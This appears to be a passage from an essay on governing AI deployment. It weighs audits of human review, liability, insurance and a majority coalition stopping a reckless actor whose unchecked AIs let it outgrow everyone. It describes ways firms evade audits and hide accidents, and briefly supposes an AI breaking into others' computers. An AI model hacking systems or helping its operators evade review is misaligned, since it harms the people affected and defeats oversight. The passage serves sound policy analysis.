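An audit law would send auditors to check whether a group's reviewers actually review what they approve. Auditors can compare approval times with the length of the documents, and they can plant errors to see whether anyone notices. If reviewers approve forty-page plans in ninety seconds, the auditors will report that the review is inadequate. An annual audit doesn't delay individual purchases, but it can penalize a rival that only pretends to review them.

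A company gains by hiring a lenient auditor or by moving the work to a country without such a law. Under the EU's AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems may certify their own compliance, which makes it easy to be lenient. Regulators can make both harder by choosing the auditors themselves and by auditing any company that sells in their market, wherever it does the work. They would still have to find AI systems that a company uses in secret and never sells.

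Making a group liable for the damage its AI does gives it a reason to review whatever might cause damage, and requires no inspectors until something goes wrong. But the law first has to decide who is liable. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) objects that OpenAI acknowledged the "new risks" of its agents but cast the user as the responsible party. If courts also held users responsible, a developer could sell an agent that acted too quickly for its users to supervise, and the users would have to pay for the damage.

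Even strict liability deters much less when growth is fast. Suppose that 1% of the decisions made by the group with €1 billion would do damage that a week of review would prevent. If its resources double every 20 years, skipping the week is worth about €670,000, so the prospect of €67 million in damages is enough to make it wait. If they double every year, skipping the week is worth €13 million, and the damages would have to exceed €1.3 billion. The group has only €1 billion to lose, so a 1% chance of bankruptcy isn't enough to make it wait.

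Compulsory insurance would help, since the insurer could pay more than the group owns and would charge the group for the risk. Insurers would then want proof of careful review and might do some of the auditors' work. But a group gains by hiding its accidents, which is easiest when the harm is spread thinly over many people or comes years later.

### A majority that stops a reckless minority

Christiano suggests that a careful majority could stop a reckless minority without its consent. If the majority held 99% of all resources, it could cut the minority off from trade, computer chips and electricity, or use force.

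The coalition would have to act in time. If everyone else spends as long reviewing their AIs' work as the AIs spend doing it, a rival that skips review and starts with 1% of influence overtakes them all combined after a little more than thirteen of its own doublings. That takes about thirteen years if its resources double yearly and about thirteen months if they double monthly. If the coalition spends a year arguing about what to do, a rival that doubles yearly grows from 1% to 1.4%, while one that doubles monthly reaches 39% and might by then be able to defend itself.

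The members would also be tempted to leave the work of stopping the rival to others. Each of the 99 coalitions would benefit if the other 98 did it, and would benefit even more if it kept selling chips to the rival. The group could detect large chip shipments fairly easily but might not notice that a member had quietly stopped reviewing.

It would also have to decide what counts as reckless. An AI that breaks into other people's computers gives the majority a clear reason to act. But the Delegating group's AI may only have bought power stations a week sooner than its neighbours, with its owners' approval. From outside, the group would look like a well-run company until it had grown too large to stop. If the careful and the careless each hold half of the resources, as the two groups did at the start, there is also no majority to act against the careless.
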